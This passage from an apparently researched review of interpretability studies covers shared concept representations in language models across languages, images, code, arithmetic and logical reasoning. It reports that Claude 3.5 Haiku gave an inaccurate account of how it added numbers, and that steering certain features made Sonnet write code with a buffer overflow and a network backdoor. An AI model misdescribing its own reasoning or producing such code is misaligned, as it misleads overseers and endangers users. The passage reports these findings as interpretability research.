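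These results help to explain why a shared alphabet matters. A Greek letter identifies the language immediately, while a Latin letter could belong to any of dozens. In four recent open models, Blum and colleagues found that the overlap between a language's vocabulary and that of English predicted how consistently the model answered factual questions in both, with an average correlation of 0.69. Research cited in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) found that writing a non-Latin language in Latin letters instead of its usual script activates a largely different set of language-related features. Harrasse and colleagues found another problem in Arabic. Their tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, which the first few layers had to reassemble before they could do anything else.

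Some of Blum and colleagues' models transferred facts without any fact appearing in both languages, whereas Doshi and colleagues' networks never aligned without mixed sentences. The likely reason is that names, cities and years looked the same in both of Blum and colleagues' languages. These shared items could have connected the two languages, as "Paris" or "1911" might in real text. Languages with different scripts share fewer of them.

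Blum and colleagues conclude that facts transfer between languages only when the model's codes for those languages unify. Their experiments show that changing the data changes both the codes and the transfer, but they did not edit the codes directly, whereas Anthropic did so in the antonym circuit. They also tested only two languages at a time and only facts that take a single step to recall. Sharing could differ between kinds of fact in the same model. One model recalled years perfectly across languages but not cities, although it knew both perfectly within each language.

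Completely unifying representations across languages would not always be desirable. Blum and colleagues note that some questions need an answer specific to a language or culture. Someone who asks in Japanese which side of the road to drive on probably wants a different answer from someone who asks in German.

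## Concepts shared by text, images and abstract discussion

A feature that responds to both a photograph of a bridge and a sentence about the bridge is less tied to the form of the input than one that responds to both "small" and "petit", which are both text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported many features that respond to both images and text in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model.

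"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes three sparse autoencoders trained on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where the researchers expected to find abstract features. The smallest autoencoder had about 1 million features and the largest about 34 million. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and these reproduced at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the largest autoencoder's features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that did.

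The autoencoders' training data contained no pictures. If one of their features responds to both a photograph and related text, the autoencoder cannot have learned that connection itself, so Sonnet must already represent the two along a similar direction.

### The Golden Gate Bridge and errors in code

The strongest activations of one feature in the largest autoencoder are almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and famous monuments activate it weakly. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after deleting any English in brackets. In every example, this feature had a higher average activation than any other.

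In the test with photographs, the researchers excluded every feature that was also active for a picture of Taylor Swift, because some features respond to almost any picture. Of the remaining features, the bridge feature was the most active for a picture of the bridge. The next two were features for places and phone numbers in San Francisco.

The researchers held the feature at a fixed value on prompts that would not normally activate it. When they set it to ten times its highest observed value, Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers had named the feature only from the inputs that activate it, so its effect on the output was a separate check on the name. However, a value this high is far outside the model's normal operation.

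The boundaries of a feature for errors in code are less obvious, and the researchers mapped them by testing a series of cases. The misspelled variable "rihgt" activates the feature in Python, C and Scheme, but the same misspelling in an English sentence about walking directions does not, so it is not a general typo detector. The feature also activates on code errors that involve no typo, such as dividing by zero, adding text to a number and asserting that 1 equals 2. These errors look very different, but each one prevents the program from doing what it was written to do.

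When researchers steered Sonnet by setting this feature to three times its maximum activation, the model produced an error message for a correct program that adds two numbers. With the feature set to minus five times its maximum, Sonnet ignored the misspelling in the faulty version and gave the result the correct program would have produced. When the researchers also added the marker that opens a new line of code, the model rewrote the function without the mistake, although this depended on details of the prompt. These examples all used Python, so they do not establish that the feature has the same influence in C or Scheme.

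Few of the code features were this general. Features for Python syntax partly carried over to related languages such as Java, but not to more distant ones such as Haskell. The error feature was the only concrete example the researchers had found of a more general code feature.

Another feature responds to functions that add, whatever their names. It is active on the name "bar" when the program defines bar as adding two numbers, but not when bar multiplies them. It is also active when bar only calls a second function that does the adding. When the researchers held the feature at five times its maximum activation, Sonnet's output gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and described the function as adding its inputs.

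### Flawed code and discussion of flaws

Some of Sonnet's features respond both to examples of something and to general discussion of it. One is active for code with security flaws, for abstract discussion of such flaws, and for pictures of people getting past security measures. Another, for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system, responds to written discussion of them and to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. Jewellery looks nothing like text about hacking, so the concept may be better described as hidden access than as computer backdoors.

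The security-flaw feature also affects the code that Sonnet writes. In a C program that copies a greeting, the unsteered model reserved one byte more than the length of the text, because C marks the end of a text with an extra byte. With the feature at five times its maximum, Sonnet left out the extra byte, so the copy would run past the end of the reserved memory, an error called a buffer overflow that attackers can exploit. The steered program also failed to release its memory. Steering with the backdoor feature produced a program that opens a network port and has a variable named "socket_backdoor".

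A representation that covers both security flaws and discussion of them could let a model use what it learned from security articles when it checks a program. But the model needs other features to tell the two apart, because someone who asks what a buffer overflow is needs an explanation, while someone whose program contains one needs a repair. Templeton and colleagues make a similar point about dishonesty, distinguishing knowing about lies from being capable of lying and from actually lying.

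### A diagnosis that the prompt never names

A description can activate the same features as a name. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Features for the Los Angeles Lakers, Los Angeles and California were active, although the sentence mentions none of them. All three were among the five features whose removal most reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The researchers describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked.

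In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a medical case with the methods they used for the antonym circuit. They described a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which one other symptom to ask about. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

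The prompt did not contain the word "preeclampsia", but several features for the condition were active, including one that responds most strongly to the word itself. Pregnancy features contributed most to activating them, followed by blood pressure features. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which represent a competing diagnosis, were also active.

When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its other symptoms also switched off. The model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders. A list of symptoms that didn't name the illness had therefore activated features the model also uses when the illness is named, and those features influenced its response. These are the first two steps needed for a learned response to transfer to a new case.

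The symptoms were textbook ones, which makes the case easy. The result was less clear for another patient, a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, both contributed to this answer, but the listed symptoms only weakly activated the features for acute coronary syndrome. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses. They also report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes.

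### Abstract concepts in models that read pictures

Later research compares different kinds of visual concept. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, steered six open models that take both pictures and text. For a concept such as "cat", they collected 100 pairs of pictures, one with a cat and one without, and averaged the differences in activations:

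v = average of (h with the concept − h without it)

They then added v to the activations of one layer at a time while the model processed other inputs, and counted how often it mentioned the concept. When this works, a vector made entirely from pictures leads the model to write a particular word. Conversely, Gan and colleagues (2025), whom Deng and colleagues cite, used vectors from text to improve models' understanding of pictures.

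Deng and colleagues measured how widely a concept is spread over the layers by subtracting the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, from 1. If steering worked equally well in 40% of the layers and not at all in the rest, the spread would be 0.4. They calculated this spread for three outcomes: how often the model mentioned the concept, how close its answer was to the concept in meaning, and how much steering raised the score of the concept's word as a possible next token.

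| Type of concept | Success rate at the best layer | Spread, by mentions | Spread, by meaning | Spread, by word score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities (cat, apple) | 58.7% | 0.071 | 0.024 | 0.932 |
| Visual styles (cartoon) | 25.7% | 0.338 | 0.053 | 0.965 |
| Emotions (happiness) | 75.4% | 0.341 | 0.052 | 0.899 |
| Abstract concepts (justice, danger) | 25.3% | 0.429 | 0.038 | 0.942 |

When success is judged by mentions, steering towards an entity works in only a few layers, while steering towards an abstract concept works about equally well in many layers. Deng and colleagues conclude that models store entities in particular places and distribute abstract concepts across the network. The other two measures give this conclusion much weaker support, because entities and abstract concepts differ little on either.

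The low success rate for abstract concepts could also distort the result. If a model occasionally mentions danger wherever the vector is added, its success rate will be uniformly low, which counts as a wide spread. Low success rates cannot fully explain the result, because emotions had a high success rate and a fairly wide spread.

The spread of abstract concepts increased with model size, from 0.30 to 0.41 between the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL and from 0.31 to 0.41 between the 4- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. Deng and colleagues suggest that complex concepts need the extra layers of a larger model. They also say that entities tend to become more localised with size, but the spread of entities barely fell in Qwen3-VL, from 0.089 to 0.083, and rose in Gemma 3, from 0.012 to 0.099. A wider spread did not always make steering easier. When steered at its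 best layer, the larger Qwen3-VL mentioned the abstract concept 16% of the time, compared with 17% for the smaller one.

A model that can state a fact about a building when given its name might fail to do so when given a photograph, much as models fail to state some facts in Persian that they can state in English. Deng and colleagues' experiments do not test this, because they measure whether a model mentions a concept, not what the model can recall about it. They do provide evidence of a related gap between recognising something in a picture and using it.

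Drawing an extra line on the figure makes many geometry problems easier. Deng and colleagues made a vector from figures with and without such lines and added it while models worked on problems. This made words for relations, such as "parallel", more likely, but not words for actions, such as "connect" and "extend". None of the three models tested on full problems improved significantly, and they tried to construct an extra line at most 15.3% of the time.

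Deng and colleagues conclude that the models treat the lines as part of the picture and not as a step towards a solution. This result may be partly due to making the vector from figures with and without an extra line, since neither kind of figure shows the decision to draw it. A vector made by comparing written solutions that add a line with solutions that don't would better test whether models represent the strategy.

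### How far to trust a learned feature

Templeton and colleagues chose their introductory examples because they were easy to interpret, and they say that these do not represent all the features. Randomly sampled features are harder to interpret. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) automatically labelled features from ordinary autoencoders trained on four small language models. Between 4% and 10% of the labels, depending on the model, passed their strict threshold for clarity. A feature whose label fails might still represent something real that the labelling method cannot describe, but the bridge feature is clearly not typical.

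Even a well-chosen label fits a feature's strong activations better than its weak ones. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 text samples for each of the four introductory features in Sonnet, and found the strongest activations highly consistent with the labels and the weak ones less so. For example, a feature for transport infrastructure was weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use. Weak activation might represent a loose association or low confidence, or the autoencoder might have separated the features imperfectly.

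Strong activation is a poor guide to which features matter. In the Kobe Bryant example, the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect on the answer.

Those ratings measure specificity, which is how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active. Transfer depends more on sensitivity, which is how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present. If a feature for security flaws activates only on real flaws but misses most of them in an unfamiliar setting, a response that depends on it will rarely transfer to that setting. Templeton and colleagues had difficulty measuring sensitivity rigorously because it is hard to produce an unbiased sample of text about a concept, so they made only basic checks, such as the one with translated Wikipedia sentences.

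Features can also be missing for concepts that the model knows. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. When a concept has no feature of its own, the model may still represent it through a combination of other features. Common concepts were much more likely to have their own feature. As a rough rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs an autoencoder with about a billion working features. The method is therefore least complete for rare concepts, which are the most likely to matter in an unfamiliar situation.

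Sparse autoencoders can produce plausible features even from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) describes this problem in several interpretability methods and compares it to a 2009 neuroscience experiment, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had run many statistical comparisons without correcting for their number.

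Text has a lot of structure before any network processes it. A random network still tends to give similar inputs similar activations, and an autoencoder can recover some of that structure. A feature that responds to related passages might therefore reflect the text more than anything the model learned. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

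The features in Sonnet pass some tests of this kind. There is no reason to expect a random network to have similar activations for a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and a Greek sentence about it, and a random network produces no coherent text for steering to change. However, Méloux and colleagues include causal analyses, which intervene on a network, among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of random networks.

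Two models can also use a feature differently even when it has the same meaning in both. Ognev and colleagues trained one set of features shared by four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own way of converting activations into these features and back. The shared set explained 96.6% as much of the variance as separate autoencoders did. When a label accurately described what activates a feature in one model, it usually did so in the others too, with correlations of about 0.9 on three measures of fit.

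The agreement was weaker for what the features do. Ognev and colleagues scored each labelled feature on its relation to the input and on its effect on the output. Across pairs of models, the input scores had an average correlation of 0.52 and the output scores 0.48. In some examples, steering with the same feature moved all four models towards the same concept, but features that only detect particular tokens never had a steering effect. The researchers conclude that each model uses the shared features partly in its own way. The same problem could arise inside a single model if a picture and a sentence activate one feature but later layers use it differently in the two cases. Researchers can check for this by steering with the feature in both cases.

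### The return to neurons

Some researchers now argue that much of this apparatus is unnecessary, because a model's own neurons can be interpreted. A neuron here is a single unit in one of the layers that process each token separately. It computes a number a and adds aw, where w is a fixed vector, to the activations h that later layers use. Researchers turned to learned features mainly because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept by a combination of neurons.

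Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons in Sonnet and found the features significantly more interpretable on average. They also checked whether the features merely duplicated individual neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

The case for using neurons as units of analysis grew stronger in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as the features of sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Based on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function and another 7% have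 two related ones, when each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. If this is common, it may be one way a detector for a surface pattern becomes an abstract representation. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes.

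A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its parts for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or a dominant one, though some had several unrelated roles. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. However, the comparison passages were random text, and passages on closely related topics would be harder to tell apart.

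Other models may need more neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token if loss could rise by the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still had to keep about twenty times as many as the smallest. Tracing a computation in a larger model therefore means following more neurons, even though they are a smaller share of the total.

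Using neurons directly requires no second network, so it avoids an approximation that leaves out part of the activations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods did. These results suggest that neurons are a reasonable starting point when labelled data is scarce, and that training is still worthwhile when detection has to be accurate.

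A neuron can have a single role without representing an abstract concept. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judged neurons by what they add to the output as well as by what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper. Its role is consistent, but the link between the two questions is a word in the answer. Asking the questions in French would help separate the word from any shared meaning, since the tool keeps its English name and the Gospel's author becomes Jean.

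## Relations and operations that apply to new content

Most of the features described so far represent a thing or a property, such as a bridge or an error in code. A model also has to represent operations, such as adding two numbers, and relations, such as being the opposite of something. Transfer then means applying the operation or relation to content unlike what the model learned it from.

### Addition without a plus sign

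The study that traced the antonym circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku also examined how the model adds 36 and 59. The model runs two computations in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits to determine that the sum ends in 5, as it does for any number ending in 6 plus any number ending in 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which is not what the researchers found inside the model.

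The last-digit computation relies on a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. This feature is also active in text that contains no sums. In a table of astronomical observations, one period begins at minute 6, and the earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature is active where the model predicts the period will end at minute 45. It is also active in a financial table in which costs rise by a steady amount.

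The researchers examined a citation in more detail. It gives the journal *Polymer* and the volume number, 36, and the model has to predict the year. The journal dates from 1960. With one volume a year, volume 1 belongs to 1960, so

year = 1959 + volume number = 1959 + 36 = 1995.

The number 1959 does not appear in the citation, so the model relies on features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. It combines these with five features that it also uses for plain sums. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The same feature therefore helps to produce 95 in a plain sum and determines the last digit of a publication year.

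The model can also use an addition as one step in a longer calculation. For the code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, it correctly gives 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9" by default, but when the context shows that a multiplication follows, they also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result.

The researchers did not explain how the model detects that a citation calls for addition, or how it selects the numbers to add. It must do both before the addition features can be useful. Without a hint, most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed at the same stage. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports another case of reuse, in which Llama applies base-10 addition to cyclic concepts (those that return to their starting point).

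### How researchers extract a function vector

The addition example comes from one model and a few selected texts. Function vectors, which make a model carry out a task shown by examples, let researchers compare many relations with a single procedure. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced them in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model many prompts that show a task by example, such as "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, France: Paris, Egypt:". Keep the prompts that it completes correctly, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
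2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from the first step. Measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer, "Cairo".
4. Select the heads that raise it most across many tasks. Add up their average outputs for one task to get that task's function vector.

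The quantity measured in the third step is the head's causal effect:

causal effect = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

If a model assigns "Cairo" a probability of 0.10 on a shuffled prompt, and replacing one head's output raises this to 0.35, the head's causal effect is 0.25.

Todd and colleagues found that a small number of attention heads carry most of the information about a task. Adding a function vector to a model's activations can make it perform the task in a prompt with no examples, or in the middle of ordinary prose. Adding two vectors together can, to some extent, make the model perform a more complex task. The vectors often encode which answers are possible, but that information alone was not enough to reconstruct the vectors.

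A model may form different function vectors for the same task when it is requested in different ways, so a vector that works in unfamiliar text may not represent the task abstractly. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared function vectors from examples with those from written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". To extract vectors from instructions, they replaced the original procedure's shuffled examples with uninformative text, including instructions for other tasks. These vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

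The models mostly used different heads for the instructions and the examples. Of the 20 most important heads for each, only 7 were the same in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which suggests that they contain different information. However, in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger intervention.

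### Which heads drive the answer and which encode the relation

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether the heads that cause the right answer also represent the relation in the same way across formats. The seven relations were antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple and fruit), causes and effects (rain and wet), translation, past tenses and plurals. Each relation came in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. Each combination of relation and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

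They ranked the attention heads by causal effect, averaged over the relations and formats, and then again by how consistently each head encodes a relation. For the consistency ranking, they compared a head's outputs u and v on every pair of prompts by cosine similarity:

similarity = u·v ÷ (length of u × length of v)

This is 1 when the two outputs point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The head's concept score is then

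concept score = ρ(similarity of each pair, whether the pair shares a relation),

where the second item is 1 if both prompts show the same relation and 0 if they do not. The symbol ρ stands for Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how far high values in one list go with high values in the other. A head gets a high score if its output for an English antonym question resembles its output for French and multiple-choice antonym questions but not its output for plurals. Adding up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a concept vector.

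The two rankings had almost no heads in common near the top:

| Model | Shared heads in the top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The two sets are somewhat related, since they share more heads in the largest Qwen model (13) than chance would produce. Both sets also lie in similar layers.

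In the larger Llama model, function vectors grouped prompts by format. Vectors from the same type of format had an average similarity of 0.90, even though they covered different relations. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Concept vectors grouped prompts by relation but kept some trace of the format. Function vectors still grouped by format when Opiełka and colleagues had the model answer multiple-choice prompts with the word itself instead of a letter, so the letter answers alone don't explain the grouping.

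Patching within one format might favour heads that are tied to that format, so the researchers also copied activations between formats, in all six directions. The five heads with the highest concept scores were never among the five with the largest effects. This check provides little evidence about multiple-choice answers, because copying activations into multiple-choice prompts barely changed them. The largest effect of any head there was 0.02, compared with 0.12 to 0.41 in the other directions. But copying from multiple-choice prompts into open English ones had an effect of up to 0.23, mostly through the usual function-vector heads. These heads can therefore pass some information about a task between formats, even though their outputs in the two formats look unrelated.

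### Steering "salty" towards "sweet"

To see what each kind of vector does, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mix two tasks. Some examples in the prompt give a word's antonym and others its French translation, and the model then responds to a new word. For "salty", the unsteered 70-billion-parameter Llama gave a 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added antonym vectors taken from each format. The table shows the largest changes in probability, in percentage points.

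| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 (starts of French words) | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions in English | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

In the multiple-choice prompts, every answer began with a bracket, as in "(d)". The function vector from these prompts made the model open a bracket even though it had no options. The concept vector from the same prompts promoted "sweet".

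Antonyms are a favourable case for this comparison because the researchers chose the steering strength and number of heads that worked best on antonym prompts across the three formats. For the other relations, function vectors generally had the larger effect when the formats matched. Concept vectors had smaller effects that varied less between formats.

In a further test, the examples were Spanish antonyms and Spanish-to-English translations. A concept vector taken from English antonyms steered the model towards the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive), rather than an English word. Apparently, the vector strengthened the antonym task while the prompt determined the language. The operation and the language were similarly separable in Claude's antonym circuit.

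Concept vectors can strengthen a task that is already present in the prompt, but they usually can't start one. They had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. In earlier tests by the same researchers, function vectors produced the right response in about 50% of such cases in the smaller Llama model and 58% in the larger one, compared with 14% and 2% for concept vectors.

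A model can therefore have an abstract code for a relation even if its behaviour depends mainly on something else. If the model learns to answer antonym questions in one format, the heads that produce the answer may depend on that format, even though other heads represent all antonym questions alike. In that case, finding a shared code is weak evidence that the learned response will carry over. The steering results show that later layers can use the code across formats when steering strengthens it, but they don't show how much those layers normally use it.

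Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. Concept heads might detect which relation is present and pass this to the function-vector heads, which carry it out, or the concept heads might be a backup that the model does not normally need. Disabling the concept heads and checking whether the function-vector heads still produce the right output would help decide between these explanations.

### "Next" and "previous"

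Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson had already found, in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), that some relations lack a stable code of this kind. They studied antonyms, categories, translation, "previous" and "next" in the two Llama models. The prompts for "next" included familiar sequences, such as Monday followed by Tuesday, and rows of letters or words in which the answer came just after an asterisk.

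The best head for the verbal relations had a concept score of 0.75, but no head scored above 0.16 for "previous" and "next". The larger model nevertheless answered 98% of the familiar-list questions and 62% of the asterisk questions correctly. It must have done these tasks without relying on one shared code that the researchers could detect.

They then gave the larger model letter puzzles in which "abc" changes to "abd" and the model has to change another string in the same way. The prompt included the alphabet to use. Accuracy was 35% with the ordinary alphabet, 10% when it was slightly shuffled and zero when it was heavily shuffled. A person who understands "next" as a relation between positions could work out the answer from the shuffled alphabet, so the model seems to have relied on the memorised order. But it probably had trouble with the puzzles themselves too, since its accuracy was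 low even with the ordinary alphabet.

The method might also have missed the code. Cosine similarity only detects a code that points in a consistent direction, and the researchers acknowledge that "next" could be represented in a more complicated way. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports that context moves each concept in its own direction, so no single vector captures the change. It also reports that the arrangement of concepts relative to each other remains similar across models. It is also debatable whether the day after Monday and the letter to the right of an asterisk involve quite the same relation.

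For relations that have a stable code, the code forms as the model reads the examples. With one example, concept vectors mostly grouped by format, and with two they began to group by relation. Sometimes the concept vector represented the right relation but the model still gave the wrong word.

### The same reasoning in prose, mathematics and code

Human languages have much in common, so a change of language is a fairly mild test of abstraction. Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, expressed 18 reasoning concepts, such as set intersection and causal chains, in English, Chinese and French prose, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps. They tested five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. A classifier trained to identify the concept from a model's activations on one form was right 33% to 60% of the time on another form, depending on the model, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

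The form of the text still influenced the activations much more than the concept did. In the full activations, the correlation with form was 0.43 to 0.53, and the correlation with concept was 0.10 to 0.20. Yuan and Su therefore looked for a small part of the activations that represents the concept. They averaged the activations for each concept over all its forms, which cancels much of the effect of form, and found the ten directions along which these averages differ most. Within those directions, the correlation with concept rose to 0.32 to 0.37, while the correlation with form fell almost to zero in four of the five models.

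Yuan and Su call this a format-agnostic reasoning subspace and report that it is causally sufficient for reasoning across forms. Their main evidence is that when they replaced only the values along these ten directions with those for the same concept in another form, between 90% and 96% of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. But replacing the values along ten random directions preserved about 99%, so a high figure may only mean that the replacement had little effect. A stronger test would be to insert the values for a different concept and check whether the output changed to match that concept.

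Removing the directions entirely provides better evidence that the model uses them. This changed the model's predictions by between 0.05 and 0.43, on a scale where 0 means no change, while removing five directions tied to the form of the input changed them by between 0.70 and 2.02. As with the concept vectors, the abstract code has some influence, but the codes for form have more.

When the researchers copied all the activations at the last token, English prose was far more compatible with mathematics than with code. The overlap in likely next tokens was 65% to 73% for mathematics and 16% to 22% for Python. The researchers suggest that prose and mathematics both state what is true, whereas code specifies a procedure. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the overlap between English and Chinese prose was only 27% to 50%. The overlap probably also depends on which tokens tend to follow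 each kind of text.

### Steering towards logical form

In logic, an argument's validity does not depend on its content. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion but is invalid, because the premises could be true even if roses were not flowers. Like people, language models often accept such arguments and reject valid ones with absurd conclusions. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by steering the models.

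They paired 2,780 English arguments with versions that replace the content words with letters, such as "All X need Y". For several middle layers, they trained a small network, called an Abstractor, to convert the activations for an ordinary argument into those for an abstract one. When the model receives a new argument, it processes the text once so that the Abstractor can predict the abstract activation ĥ. It then processes the text again, with each activation h in those layers replaced by

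(1 − α)h + αĥ,

where α increases steadily from the start of the argument to its end. Unlike an ordinary steering vector, ĥ is different for every argument.

Maraia and colleagues scored the models by a measure that penalises reliance on plausibility:

score = accuracy × (1 − gap),

where the gap is the difference in accuracy between arguments whose plausibility matches their validity and arguments where the two conflict. A model that is right about 95% of the first group and 65% of the second has an accuracy of 80% if the groups are equally large, but its score is only 0.80 × 0.70, or 56%. The Abstractors had seen only English arguments. The table shows average scores for six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

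| Language of the arguments | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| English | 58.1 | 97.0 |
| French, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian, Chinese | 47.8 | 85.6 |
| Bengali, Swahili, Telugu | 52.0 | 68.4 |

In the three models used for comparison, asking for step-by-step reasoning helped much less than steering. Additional training gave results similar to steering.

The transfer to Chinese is good evidence that the models represent validity in similar directions in both languages, since an Abstractor trained on English would otherwise produce nonsense in Chinese. The gains were smaller in languages that appear less in training data, as with other kinds of transfer between languages. But the same 24 argument forms appeared in every language, so these cases were novel on the surface but not in structure.

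It is less clear that steering made the models reason abstractly. During training, the Abstractor learned to match abstract arguments of the same validity that the model had judged correctly, and to avoid those of the opposite validity. It could therefore have learned to classify validity itself and passed the result to the model. One reason to suspect this is that, in English, steered models were 4% to 17% more accurate on ordinary arguments than unsteered models were on the abstract versions. Removing the influence of content would not by itself explain that gap. Suppressing content also helps only when the content is irrelevant to the answer, and steering lowered performance on general-knowledge tests, more for factual questions than for reasoning ones.

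### Variables in attention heads

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed account of how a model applies a rule to arbitrary content. They gave Llama 3 70B two examples of a pattern made from random words and asked it to complete a third. In the ABA pattern, the third word repeats the first, as in "lamp cup lamp". In ABB, it repeats the second, as in "lamp cup cup". If the last example begins "door pen", the right answer is "door" under ABA and "pen" under ABB. The words are unrelated to the pattern, so knowing which words go together doesn't help. The model was right 95% of the time.

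Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence:

- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in the early layers, find the earlier copy of an example's third word and pass on where it was. The third word thereby gets a code for its role, A or B.
- **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, use the roles in the completed examples to predict which role comes next.
- **Retrieval heads**, in the later layers, find the word that has this role in the unfinished example and promote it as the answer.

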